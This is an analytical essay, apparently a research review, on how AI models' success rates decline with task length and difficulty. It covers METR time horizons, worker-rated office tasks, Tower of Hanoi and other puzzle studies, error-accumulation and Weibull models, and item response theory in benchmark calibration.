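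They offer a simple theory of the slope. A model completes a task if it can get through all the linked steps without a fatal mistake. Longer tasks have more such steps, and the number a model can manage varies from attempt to attempt. The slope is then

slope = γ / σ

where γ is how quickly the number of linked steps grows with human time, and σ is how much the model's endurance varies, both on a logarithmic scale. If newer models can manage more steps on average, the whole curve shifts and its slope stays the same. Since γ belongs to the tasks, a tilt requires a different σ, so larger models would have to be more consistent than smaller ones.

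Mertens and colleagues suggest another reason for the tilt. Long tasks may require extra training in how to combine the short tasks they consist of, which a model doesn't get just from being bigger. They also mention that large and small models may have followed different release schedules. The data don't show which of these explanations is right.

The parallel shift agrees with METR's data, where a single slope for all systems gave the best predictions. It doesn't support the idea that newer models have shallower curves. Among the leading models, the slope per tenfold increase changed by 0.027 per year of release date (standard error 0.031). The tilt, however, suggests that systems can differ in slope by amounts too small to detect with METR's 228 tasks.

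### Why a flat curve makes progress look fast

In the July data, the task length that the leading models can handle at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months. That is faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, although the models' success rates rose much more slowly. The explanation is the division behind a doubling time:

doublings per year = yearly gain in log-odds / slope per doubling

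For the leading models the gain was 0.41 a year and the slope 0.093, which gives 4.4 doublings a year. If a curve is nearly flat, a small lift moves the point where it crosses 50% a very long way. The same yearly gain would give quite different doubling times on steeper curves:

| Slope per doubling | Doubling time with a gain of 0.41 a year |
|---|---|
| 0.093 | 2.7 months |
| 0.25 | 7 months |
| 0.6 | 18 months |

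Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report how success rates change. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. On their fitted curve, success rises from 73% to 81% on five-minute tasks and from 56% to 66% on 24-hour tasks in the year from December 2024. These gains are useful, but they look much more gradual than a doubling every 2.7 months suggests.

Doubling times therefore can't be used to compare progress between studies with different slopes. The yearly gain in log-odds is a better basis for comparison, though it too depends on the tasks. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so its figures are little help in judging the pace since then.

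### How large the gap with METR really is

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope in METR's original data and got 1.08 per tenfold increase in human time, four times the 0.27 they found in their own data. But 1.08 is only about half of METR's usual slope, which is 0.6 per doubling of human time, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase.

They mention it as an unreported check and don't describe the fit, but pooling probably explains most of the difference. METR fits a separate curve to each model. Its original paper, now called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also has a chart that averages all the models, in which success falls by 7 percentage points per doubling. Near 50%, this is a slope of 0.28 per doubling, or 0.93 per tenfold increase, which is close to 1.08.

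Averaging flattens the curve because the models in that paper differed so widely in ability. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes. Models reach their limits at different task lengths, so the average declines more gradually than each model's own curve. If the models' horizons had a standard deviation of four doublings, the formula for averaged slopes would reduce a slope of 0.6 per doubling to about 0.35, or 1.15 per tenfold increase in task length.

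Pooling models does not seem to explain the flat curve in the worker study. When Mertens and colleagues let each model have its own overall level of success, the slope went from 0.24 to 0.25, with controls for rater characteristics such as age and education in both cases. They also found that curves for individual models were not systematically steeper than the pooled one. The fairest comparison is therefore between METR's slope of 2.0 and their 0.25, which is about an eightfold difference.

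### Short tasks and errors in reported time

METR's shortest tasks explain little of the gap between its slope and the worker study's. These tasks take a person a few seconds, recent models almost never fail them, and the worker study has nothing like them. But when Mertens and colleagues left them out, the pooled slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data can't explain the gap either, because it ends at 30 minutes and nearly 90% of the workers' estimates are longer than that.

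Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve. To see by how much, Mertens and colleagues ran a simulation that started from a slope of 1.08 and added random errors to the reported times. The slope fell to the 0.27 they had found only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

The simulation may understate the importance of errors because it adds noise to times that already contain some. The flattening depends on how much of the existing spread is noise. Noise would have to make up three quarters of the variance to flatten the slope from 1.08 to 0.27. Given the spread of the reported times, that requires a median error of only about a factor of 2.5, not much worse than the factor of 2 typical of METR's own estimates.

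Even so, errors in the reported times probably don't fully explain the shallow slope. If three quarters of the variance were noise, the true times of the middle 80% of tasks would span a factor of about 8, while the reported times span a factor of 70. A factor of 8 is implausibly narrow for a collection that runs from restaurant bills to leadership programmes. If the errors were like those in METR's estimates, noise would make up about 40% of the variance, and the true slope would be about 0.45 per tenfold, or 0.14 per doubling. That is steeper than the measured slope but still well under METR's cutoff.

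The slope was almost the same whether Mertens and colleagues used workers' estimates of how long the task takes from before or after they read five answers. Any misjudgment caused by reading the answers therefore had little effect on the slope.

### What the prompt and the word limit leave out

The 700-word limit seems a more promising explanation. A person who spends a week on a leadership programme interviews managers, checks budgets, negotiates with a union and writes a long document. The model only has to describe a programme in a page or two, which may be hardly more text than the restaurant bills need. If the model's work stays about the same while the human time rises from minutes to days, we should expect a flat curve, as on the video benchmarks. The limit applied to every answer, so we can't tell from the study how much steeper the curve would be without it.

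Self-contained prompts probably work in the same direction. People doing a long office job spend much of their time finding out the facts and what other people want, but here the prompt supplies all of that. METR's paper suggests that this matters. Its researchers scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks of equal length, the models did worse on the messier ones, and they struggled in particular to seek out relevant information themselves. If long jobs are usually messier than short ones, a self-contained prompt makes the long jobs easier by a larger amount.

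People who know the context also finish tasks faster. When METR timed people on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. The workers in the MIT study were estimating times for a familiar occupation, so their figures may be shorter than METR's for comparable work. If they were shorter by the same ratio for all tasks, the curve would only shift sideways. It would flatten only if experience saved proportionally more time on short tasks than on long ones.

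Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their format excludes tasks that involve opening files, using software or communicating repeatedly with other people. They reduced the problem by keeping only examples that workers considered realistic and representative. But a worker can find a scenario realistic even if the job would require much more than a 700-word answer.

### Judging by reading

METR's scorer typically runs the code or compares the result with a known answer, so one hidden mistake can fail an eight-hour task. The workers only read the answers. They can easily spot an error in a restaurant bill by adding up the items, but a flaw in a leadership programme might not appear until months after it starts. If workers miss more mistakes in long tasks than in short ones, they pass too many long tasks, which flattens the curve.

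Stricter standards did not produce a steeper curve. In the March data, the slope was 0.31 per tenfold increase for minimally sufficient answers, 0.30 for average quality and 0.23 for superior quality. A lenient pass mark is therefore less likely to explain the flatness, but mistakes that the raters missed still could.

Raters also differ in strictness, and averaging over strict and lenient raters flattens a curve just as averaging over easy and hard tasks does. But these differences alone can't explain much of the gap. Strictness would need a standard deviation of about 6.5 log-odds units to reduce 1.08 to 0.27. A rater one standard deviation stricter than average would then accept fewer than 1 in 500 of the answers that an average rater accepts half the time.

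Careless rating could also flatten the curve, since random ratings have no slope, but it seems to have had little effect here. Raters who passed all four attention checks produced a slope of 0.267, and those who failed one produced 0.272. The order of the answers mattered more. The slope was 0.36 in the first 12,640 ratings, when the models' answers appeared in a fixed order, and 0.24 after Mertens and colleagues adopted the better procedure of shuffling them.

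Nobody has measured the three explanations that could account for the largest share of an eightfold gap, which are short answers, complete prompts and mistakes that a reader can't see. They would also explain why computer work has the same flat slope as everything else in the study. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, but on curves this flat, the format of the test alone could produce differences of that size. An experiment could separate the effect of format from real differences between kinds of work by giving models the same office tasks twice, once as a 150-word prompt and once as a folder of files with a full piece of work to deliver, and having workers check the results in detail.

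## Puzzles and long procedures of adjustable size

In some puzzles, the experimenter can set the difficulty exactly. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks take 127 moves and 8 take 255.

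Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the length of the task without changing the rules. The slope of success against the number of disks is therefore a slope per doubling of length, much like METR's. But nobody has to estimate the task's length, and the curve isn't flattened by a mixture of easy and hard tasks at each length.

### Apple's puzzle study

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested AI models on four such puzzles at Apple. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used:

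- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern

The study focused on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. One illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

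Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges of complexity. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used less text. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). This shortening was strongest in o3-mini.

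Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with 5 disks and almost never with 8. If we take "almost perfectly" as 95% and "almost never" as 5%, its log-odds of success fell by about 2 each time the solution doubled in length, more than three times the slope on METR's software tasks.

However, the number of moves was a poor predictor of difficulty across puzzles. The same model failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and usually made its first mistake around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models see few large River Crossing puzzles in training.

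*The Illusion of Thinking* also tested models with the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out. Their performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The paper took this as a sign of a deep limit on reasoning, an interpretation that critics attacked.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment mostly written by Claude Opus, replied within days with three main objections.

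The first was that long solutions run into output limits. In one replication, a model stopped partway through a list of moves, with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. But Lawsen's own calculation, at about 10 tokens per move, shows that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. Most of the models failed before 9. Shojaee and colleagues add that in the 8-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. The models were making illegal moves, whereas running out of space or giving up early would have left their solutions unfinished.

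The second objection was correct, because River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted failures on these unsolvable puzzles against the models. They later dropped the puzzles and pointed out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the output limit, and the model still had difficulty at around 8 disks. On solvable river crossings, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-person boat but struggled with 4 or 5 pairs and a three-person boat. A larger boat leaves many ways to get everyone across, so the number of pairs hardly measures difficulty, and a success curve plotted against it would rise and fall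 for reasons mostly unrelated to the model.

Lawsen's third objection was about the form of the answer. When asked for a short program that prints the solution, several models did very well with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate, but the idea is sound because the program is the same length for 5 disks as for 50. A model that can write it should therefore have a nearly flat success curve.

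Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. That is a fair aim, but it means the steep slope measures how performance falls when a model has to work through the steps without tools.

The difference persists in 2026 models. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models the first terms of a hidden logical formula and some fresh data, and asked for the next term. The earlier terms were always correct, so mistakes could not carry over. But the model had to cancel out the effect of every earlier term, which takes more calculation as the formula gets longer. Without tools, accuracy collapsed as depth increased, even for models such as Claude Opus 4.8. When the models could write and run code, they were nearly perfect at a depth of 255 terms.

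### Newer models on the same puzzles

Recent models can solve puzzles well beyond the limits that Apple reported in 2025. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average success rate of 73% for GPT-5-mini, a small model, on Hanoi puzzles of increasing size. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro solved a Blocks World puzzle whose shortest solution takes 666 moves. It had more trouble when the same puzzles were disguised as graph problems, but its failures did not begin at a particular length. It failed on one that needs 244 moves and solved others that need 466 and 542.

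In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) still report abrupt collapses after testing six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They define the collapse threshold as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but even a gently falling curve has such a point. They also expect accuracy to decline gradually if a model really follows an algorithm, and treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this. It predicts a sharp collapse even for a model that follows the right algorithm throughout, with a small fixed chance of error on each move.

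The most informative results come from *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), which examined errors move by move. Pushkin and Abbé told the models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, with no memory of earlier moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and spread evenly. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time.

Voting can fix random errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting on single moves to complete a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. On a hard step, however, most votes go to the same wrong move. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of Checker Jumping puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, all with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. No slope could summarise these results, because the solve rate rose and fell as the puzzles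 grew. When Pushkin and Abbé also had the model work out several moves ahead wherever votes disagreed, it solved every puzzle with up to 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17.

The hard steps also differed between models, so they don't seem to depend on the puzzle alone. Even here, where the experimenter controls the size exactly, size is only a rough measure of difficulty for a particular system.

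### What a constant risk of error predicts

If the risk of error is the same at every step and a model can't repair its mistakes, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, where p is its chance of getting one step right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length H at which success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, the task can be 693 steps long. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha and colleagues therefore think that short benchmarks can give a false impression of slowing progress.

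The formula also fixes the gap between the horizons, because p cancels out:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

99% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 = 0.0145

When we plot success against the logarithm of task length, the curves for all systems with a constant risk of failure have the same shape, and a better system's curve is just further to the right. This may be one reason a single slope fits all the systems in METR's data so well.

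The curve falls gently at first and then more steeply. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.8 where success is 80%, by 1.0 at 50% and by 1.4 at 20%. Success falls from 80% to 20% as the task becomes about 7 times longer. This looks like a cliff when the number of moves is plotted on a logarithmic axis, and plotting success against the number of disks has the same effect. The cliff disappears when success is plotted against the number of moves on an ordinary axis, because each extra move reduces the chance of success by the same small percentage.

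A constant risk of error per move doesn't fully explain the collapse Apple reported. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 95% of the 5-disk puzzles and its risk per move stayed constant, it should still have solved about two thirds of the 8-disk puzzles. Its success rate would have taken almost six extra disks to fall from 95% to 5%, but it fell that far in about three. The risk per move must therefore have risen as the puzzle grew.

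### Errors that build up

Sinha and colleagues tested one possible cause. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group they tested, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

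Its accuracy on individual turns fell too, so the risk of an error on each turn was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the conversation. With a record free of errors, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Larger models handled long texts better in general, but they were no less prone to self-conditioning.

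Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Such models also completed much longer tasks in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of additions that a model could get right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the risk of error were the same at every step, these figures would imply about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step would then let GPT-5 complete a task 18 times as long.

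So self-conditioning probably can't explain why the reasoning models Apple tested collapsed, at least if they resemble Qwen3. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a better candidate explanation. It also found that a constant risk per token fits poorly. In its account, a language model gives slightly too much attention to irrelevant parts of a long, repetitive text. These small errors add up, and the model produces a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold.

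Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q, which roughly counts the plausible ways to go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

success = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

where c is the length of the task. Success stays close to 100% while the errors are below the threshold and then drops quickly. With q = 2, the fall from 95% to 5% takes 2.9 doublings, which is close to the three extra disks in Apple's data. That match is only rough, since q varies between models and prompts and the Apple figures are approximate.

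Raju and Netrapalli's own evidence is stronger. They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Their version of the Tower of Hanoi always had 10 disks, the prompt gave a rule for every move, and only the number of moves requested varied. Accuracy still collapsed in line with the formula. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it worked once the prompt forced the model to use the same method at every length.

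A good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. But together with Sinha and colleagues' results, the fit makes Apple's explanation less likely, because a model's accuracy can fall sharply on a long procedure even when the model understands it.

### Half-lives and the Weibull curve

Results on METR's software tasks depart from constant risk in the opposite direction. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that AI agents might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. METR's 50% horizon would then be the agent's half-life. Under constant risk, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but in METR's data it is about a fifth.

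Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepts that the risk is probably not constant. What changed Ord's mind was a new analysis that fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which Barry also tried. With h for the 50% horizon and t for the length of the task, the curve is

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The shape parameter k describes how the risk changes during the task. At k = 1 the risk is constant and the curve is Ord's original one. Above 1 the risk rises, as it does with self-conditioning, and below 1 it falls. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon becomes 0.32^(1/k). To get a ratio of 0.2, we need

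k = ln 0.32 / ln 0.2 ≈ 0.7

With this value, the risk per minute falls by about a fifth each time the task length doubles. The analysis that Ord cites found k values of around 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. Newer systems had a lower overall risk but about the same k.

The next table compares this section's curves with a logistic curve that has METR's slope. All of them cross 50% at the same length.

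| Length relative to the 50% horizon | Accumulating errors, q = 2 | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | over 99.9% | 92% | 85% | 86% |
| Half | 94% | 71% | 65% | 65% |
| Same | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 16% | 25% | 32% | 35% |
| Eight times | 1% | 0.4% | 5% | 14% |

The Weibull and logistic curves are almost identical for tasks shorter than the horizon, so METR's data unsurprisingly can't separate them. The logistic curve fits very slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data.

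The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For a system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 99% horizon would be almost 4 hours with accumulating errors, 9 minutes with a constant risk, 3 minutes on the logistic curve and about 1.5 minutes on the Weibull. Ord reports a larger gap, with the Weibull's 99% horizon only a twentieth of the logistic's. Two curves that agree at both 50% and 80% can't differ that much when the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so the fits behind Ord's figure must disagree at 50% or 80%. Ord's conclusion that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain still seems right.

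### From uniform puzzles to mixed tasks

The estimates of k come from success rates on different tasks of different lengths, and nobody measured the risk of failure minute by minute within a task. A value of k below 1 therefore doesn't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, perhaps because it has got past the difficult part or has learned to correct its mistakes.

A mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant within each task, with a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and 5 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 80% at 13 minutes, 50% at one hour and 22% at 6 hours. The 80% horizon is 0.22 times the 50% horizon, close to METR's ratio, even though the risk never falls during any task. At 6 hours, the agent fails nearly all the tasks with the 20-minute half-life, so its successes come almost entirely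 from the others. Zhao's analysis of repeated attempts gave weak evidence that the risk actually rises with length.

Apple's puzzles show how combining different tasks could hide sharper drops in performance. Reasoning models began to fail at about 11 moves in River Crossing, 24 in Checker Jumping and 100 to 200 in the Tower of Hanoi. Pooling the three puzzles and plotting success against the number of moves would show a decline spread over about four doublings of that number, although the models' success on the Tower of Hanoi alone fell to zero within two or three.

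METR's gradual curve could hide sharp limits like these, but performance on a single kind of real task could also decline more gradually than it does on the puzzles. A software agent can run its code, notice an error and go back, whereas Apple's simulator failed a model for one wrong move. An agent can also write a program for the repetitive parts, which removes the steep drop in the Tower of Hanoi.

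The puzzle results are most relevant to long procedures in which every step must be right and the system has no tools or checks. Success on a slightly shorter version of such a procedure is a poor guide, since a few doublings in length can separate near-certain success from near-certain failure. The length at which this happens has to be measured for each procedure and each system. The 8-disk limit did not predict where the same models would fail at River Crossing, and newer models have since exceeded that limit.

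## Exam-style benchmarks calibrated question by question

Exam questions about subjects like chemistry or law have no built-in measure of difficulty, unlike Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which have a known number of moves. Evaluators can estimate a question's difficulty from which AI models get it wrong, much as exam boards do with students. This is the most common use of item response theory (IRT) in AI evaluation. Evaluators usually use it to rank models with less testing or to find bad questions, but many of these analyses also estimate each question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones.

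### Fitting a table of models and questions

The fitting program needs only a table of right and wrong answers, not the text of the questions. It searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make that table most probable. When weak models do as well on a question as strong ones, its discrimination comes out close to zero. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many such questions had a wrong answer in the key.

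They fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. They also tried putting all six on one scale and giving each model several abilities, but a separate scale for each benchmark worked better. The discriminations on MMLU and GSM8K are therefore not in the same unit.

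On benchmarks for AI agents, performance depends as much on the scaffold (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) as on the model itself, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. The estimated ability is therefore that of the model and scaffold together.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

Once an analyst has calibrated the questions, a new model needs to answer only some of them. Hofmann and colleagues' method, Fluid Benchmarking, picks these by their Fisher information, which measures how much an answer narrows down the model's ability:

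information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here, *a* is the question's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of answering correctly. If a question has a discrimination of 2 and its difficulty equals the model's ability, *P* is 50% and the information is 1. If its difficulty is 2 units below the model's ability, *P* rises to 98% and the information drops to 0.07, because a correct answer is expected. Fluid Benchmarking selects the most informative question, updates its estimate of the model's ability from the answer, and repeats these steps for a set number of questions.

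Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six language models left out of the calibration, using 61 to 94 saved versions from each model's training. They compared it with earlier methods for choosing a small set of questions. In the table, lower numbers are better, and each row except the first two uses a different earlier method.

| Questions per benchmark | Rank error, earlier method | Rank error, Fluid | Noise, earlier method | Noise, Fluid |
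|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

Rank error is the distance between a model's predicted rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same capability. Noise is how much a model's score varies between successive saved versions. With 143 questions, Fluid Benchmarking's advantage over random selection in rank error almost disappears, but its scores are still much less noisy. On MMLU, it beat random selection on both measures with a fiftieth of the questions.

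An adaptive test measures steepness poorly, though, because it concentrates on questions that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. Every success curve passes through 50% there, whatever its slope. The same kind of calculation shows that the most informative questions about a model's slope are those it gets right about 92% or 8% of the time, which an adaptive test tends to skip.

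### Hard questions and discriminating questions

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 benchmarks using a neural network called PSN-IRT, which estimates the difficulty, discrimination, guessing floor and ceiling of each of 41,871 questions. The network predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 72% for the best traditional fitting method.

The hardest benchmarks often discriminated poorly. TheoremQA, which tests the use of scientific and mathematical theorems, was the hardest but ranked tenth for average discrimination. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, ranked third for difficulty and last for discrimination. But MATH, a set of competition problems, ranked fourth for difficulty and first for discrimination. Even the harder benchmarks contained questions with a difficulty of about 1, although the strongest models had abilities above 3.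 If such a question had a discrimination of 1, those models would get it right at least 88% of the time.

The discriminations are only weak evidence that success depends less sharply on ability in science than in competition mathematics, because Zhou and colleagues estimated them from just 12 models, eight strong ones and four chosen for being weaker. A question's discrimination therefore depends mostly on whether the eight did better than the four, and the network estimates four parameters per question from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. When they refitted the network on random subsets of the questions, the new discriminations correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 with the original ones. This is a limited check, because the same 12 models supplied the answers each time.

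In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson used 29 models to study Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They dropped 85 multiple-choice questions that no model solved and put the remaining 428 on one scale, so discriminations can be compared across subjects. The median discrimination was 1.49 overall, 2.63 in computer science and 0.77 in engineering. Some values hit the upper limit of 5 that the researchers set.

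Guessing could explain much of the gap between subjects. If most correct answers to a question are lucky guesses, strong models hardly do better on it than weak ones, so its estimated discrimination is low. The average score was only 17%, which is what random guessing would achieve on six-option questions, and the two-parameter model has no guessing floor. Engineering was the hardest subject and had only 18 questions.

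The exam also measured the strongest models least precisely, because its information peaked slightly below the middle of the ability scale and dropped sharply above it.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the exam measures a single general ability, partly because an index of how much one factor dominates came out at 0.998. The index is weak evidence because they calculated it from discriminations that already assume one ability. With 428 questions, it would also reach about 0.98 even if every question correlated at only 0.3 with that ability.

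### How far to trust a discrimination

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of these estimates, using answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks contain harmful requests, which a model passes by refusing. The others test whether models are truthful or whether they refuse harmless requests unnecessarily. The fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that all questions discriminate equally.

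To test whether the discrimination values for individual questions were reliable, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. It was only 28% as high on AdvBench and 38% as high on HarmBench.

Part of the reason is that the two-parameter model breaks down when every AI model above some ability solves a question and every one below it fails. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. With few AI models, perfect or nearly perfect splits often arise by chance, and an analyst who picks the most discriminating questions picks many of these chance splits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced the problem with priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values.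 The top questions then kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination.

So questions clearly differ in discrimination, but an estimate for a single question can be badly wrong even with nearly a hundred models. The subject differences in Humanity's Last Exam look even less reliable because they come from 29 models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) also used 29 models in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They found that a few highly discriminating questions supplied most of the information on several safety benchmarks, but some of those high discrimination estimates may be due to chance.

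Nobody knows the true discrimination of a real question, but in a simulation the researcher sets it. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, took question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial answers under three IRT models. They then compared four ways of recovering the parameters, across 18,000 conditions:

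- marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over the possible abilities while it estimates the questions (used in the safety study and for Humanity's Last Exam)
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters (used in Fluid Benchmarking)
- variational inference, a faster approximation
- a neural network of the same type as PSN-IRT

The classical methods could become too slow or demanding for large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size gave unreliable estimates of question properties and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both problems apply to Zhou and colleagues' 12 models, which fall into a strong group and a weak group. Rankings can still be accurate when the estimates for individual questions contain a good deal of error, because each model's ability is estimated from thousands of answers. But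 a question's discrimination is estimated from only one answer per model, so adding more questions doesn't make that estimate more accurate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same mathematics to whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, and Epoch now updates the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α:

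score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The advantage is that models don't all have to take the same tests. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that took both sets of benchmarks. The scale's numbers are a convention. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An earlier version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7.

A benchmark's slope measures how fast its score rises as models become more capable. This depends on how sharply each question discriminates, but also on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Even if every question separates models abruptly, the total score climbs gradually when the questions have different thresholds. For questions with the same discrimination a, and difficulties with a standard deviation of w, the formula for averaged slopes becomes

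benchmark slope = a / √(1 + 0.35 × a² × w²)

| Discrimination of each question | Spread of difficulties | Benchmark slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The first two benchmarks have the same slope, although the questions in the second are three times as discriminating. The last two have equally discriminating questions, but one slope is more than twice the other. A total score isn't enough to separate the two causes.

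In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis found that benchmarks in Epoch's data released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty Epoch uses to stabilise its fit. Lewis suggests that the newer benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, coding and reasoning, which suit the newer models, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. Older benchmarks may also look shallow because most of the models tested score near the floor or ceiling of those benchmarks.

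A narrower range of questions would also produce steeper slopes. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, left out questions that the models of the time could reliably answer. So the steeper slopes don't show that AI performance drops more abruptly on newer kinds of work.

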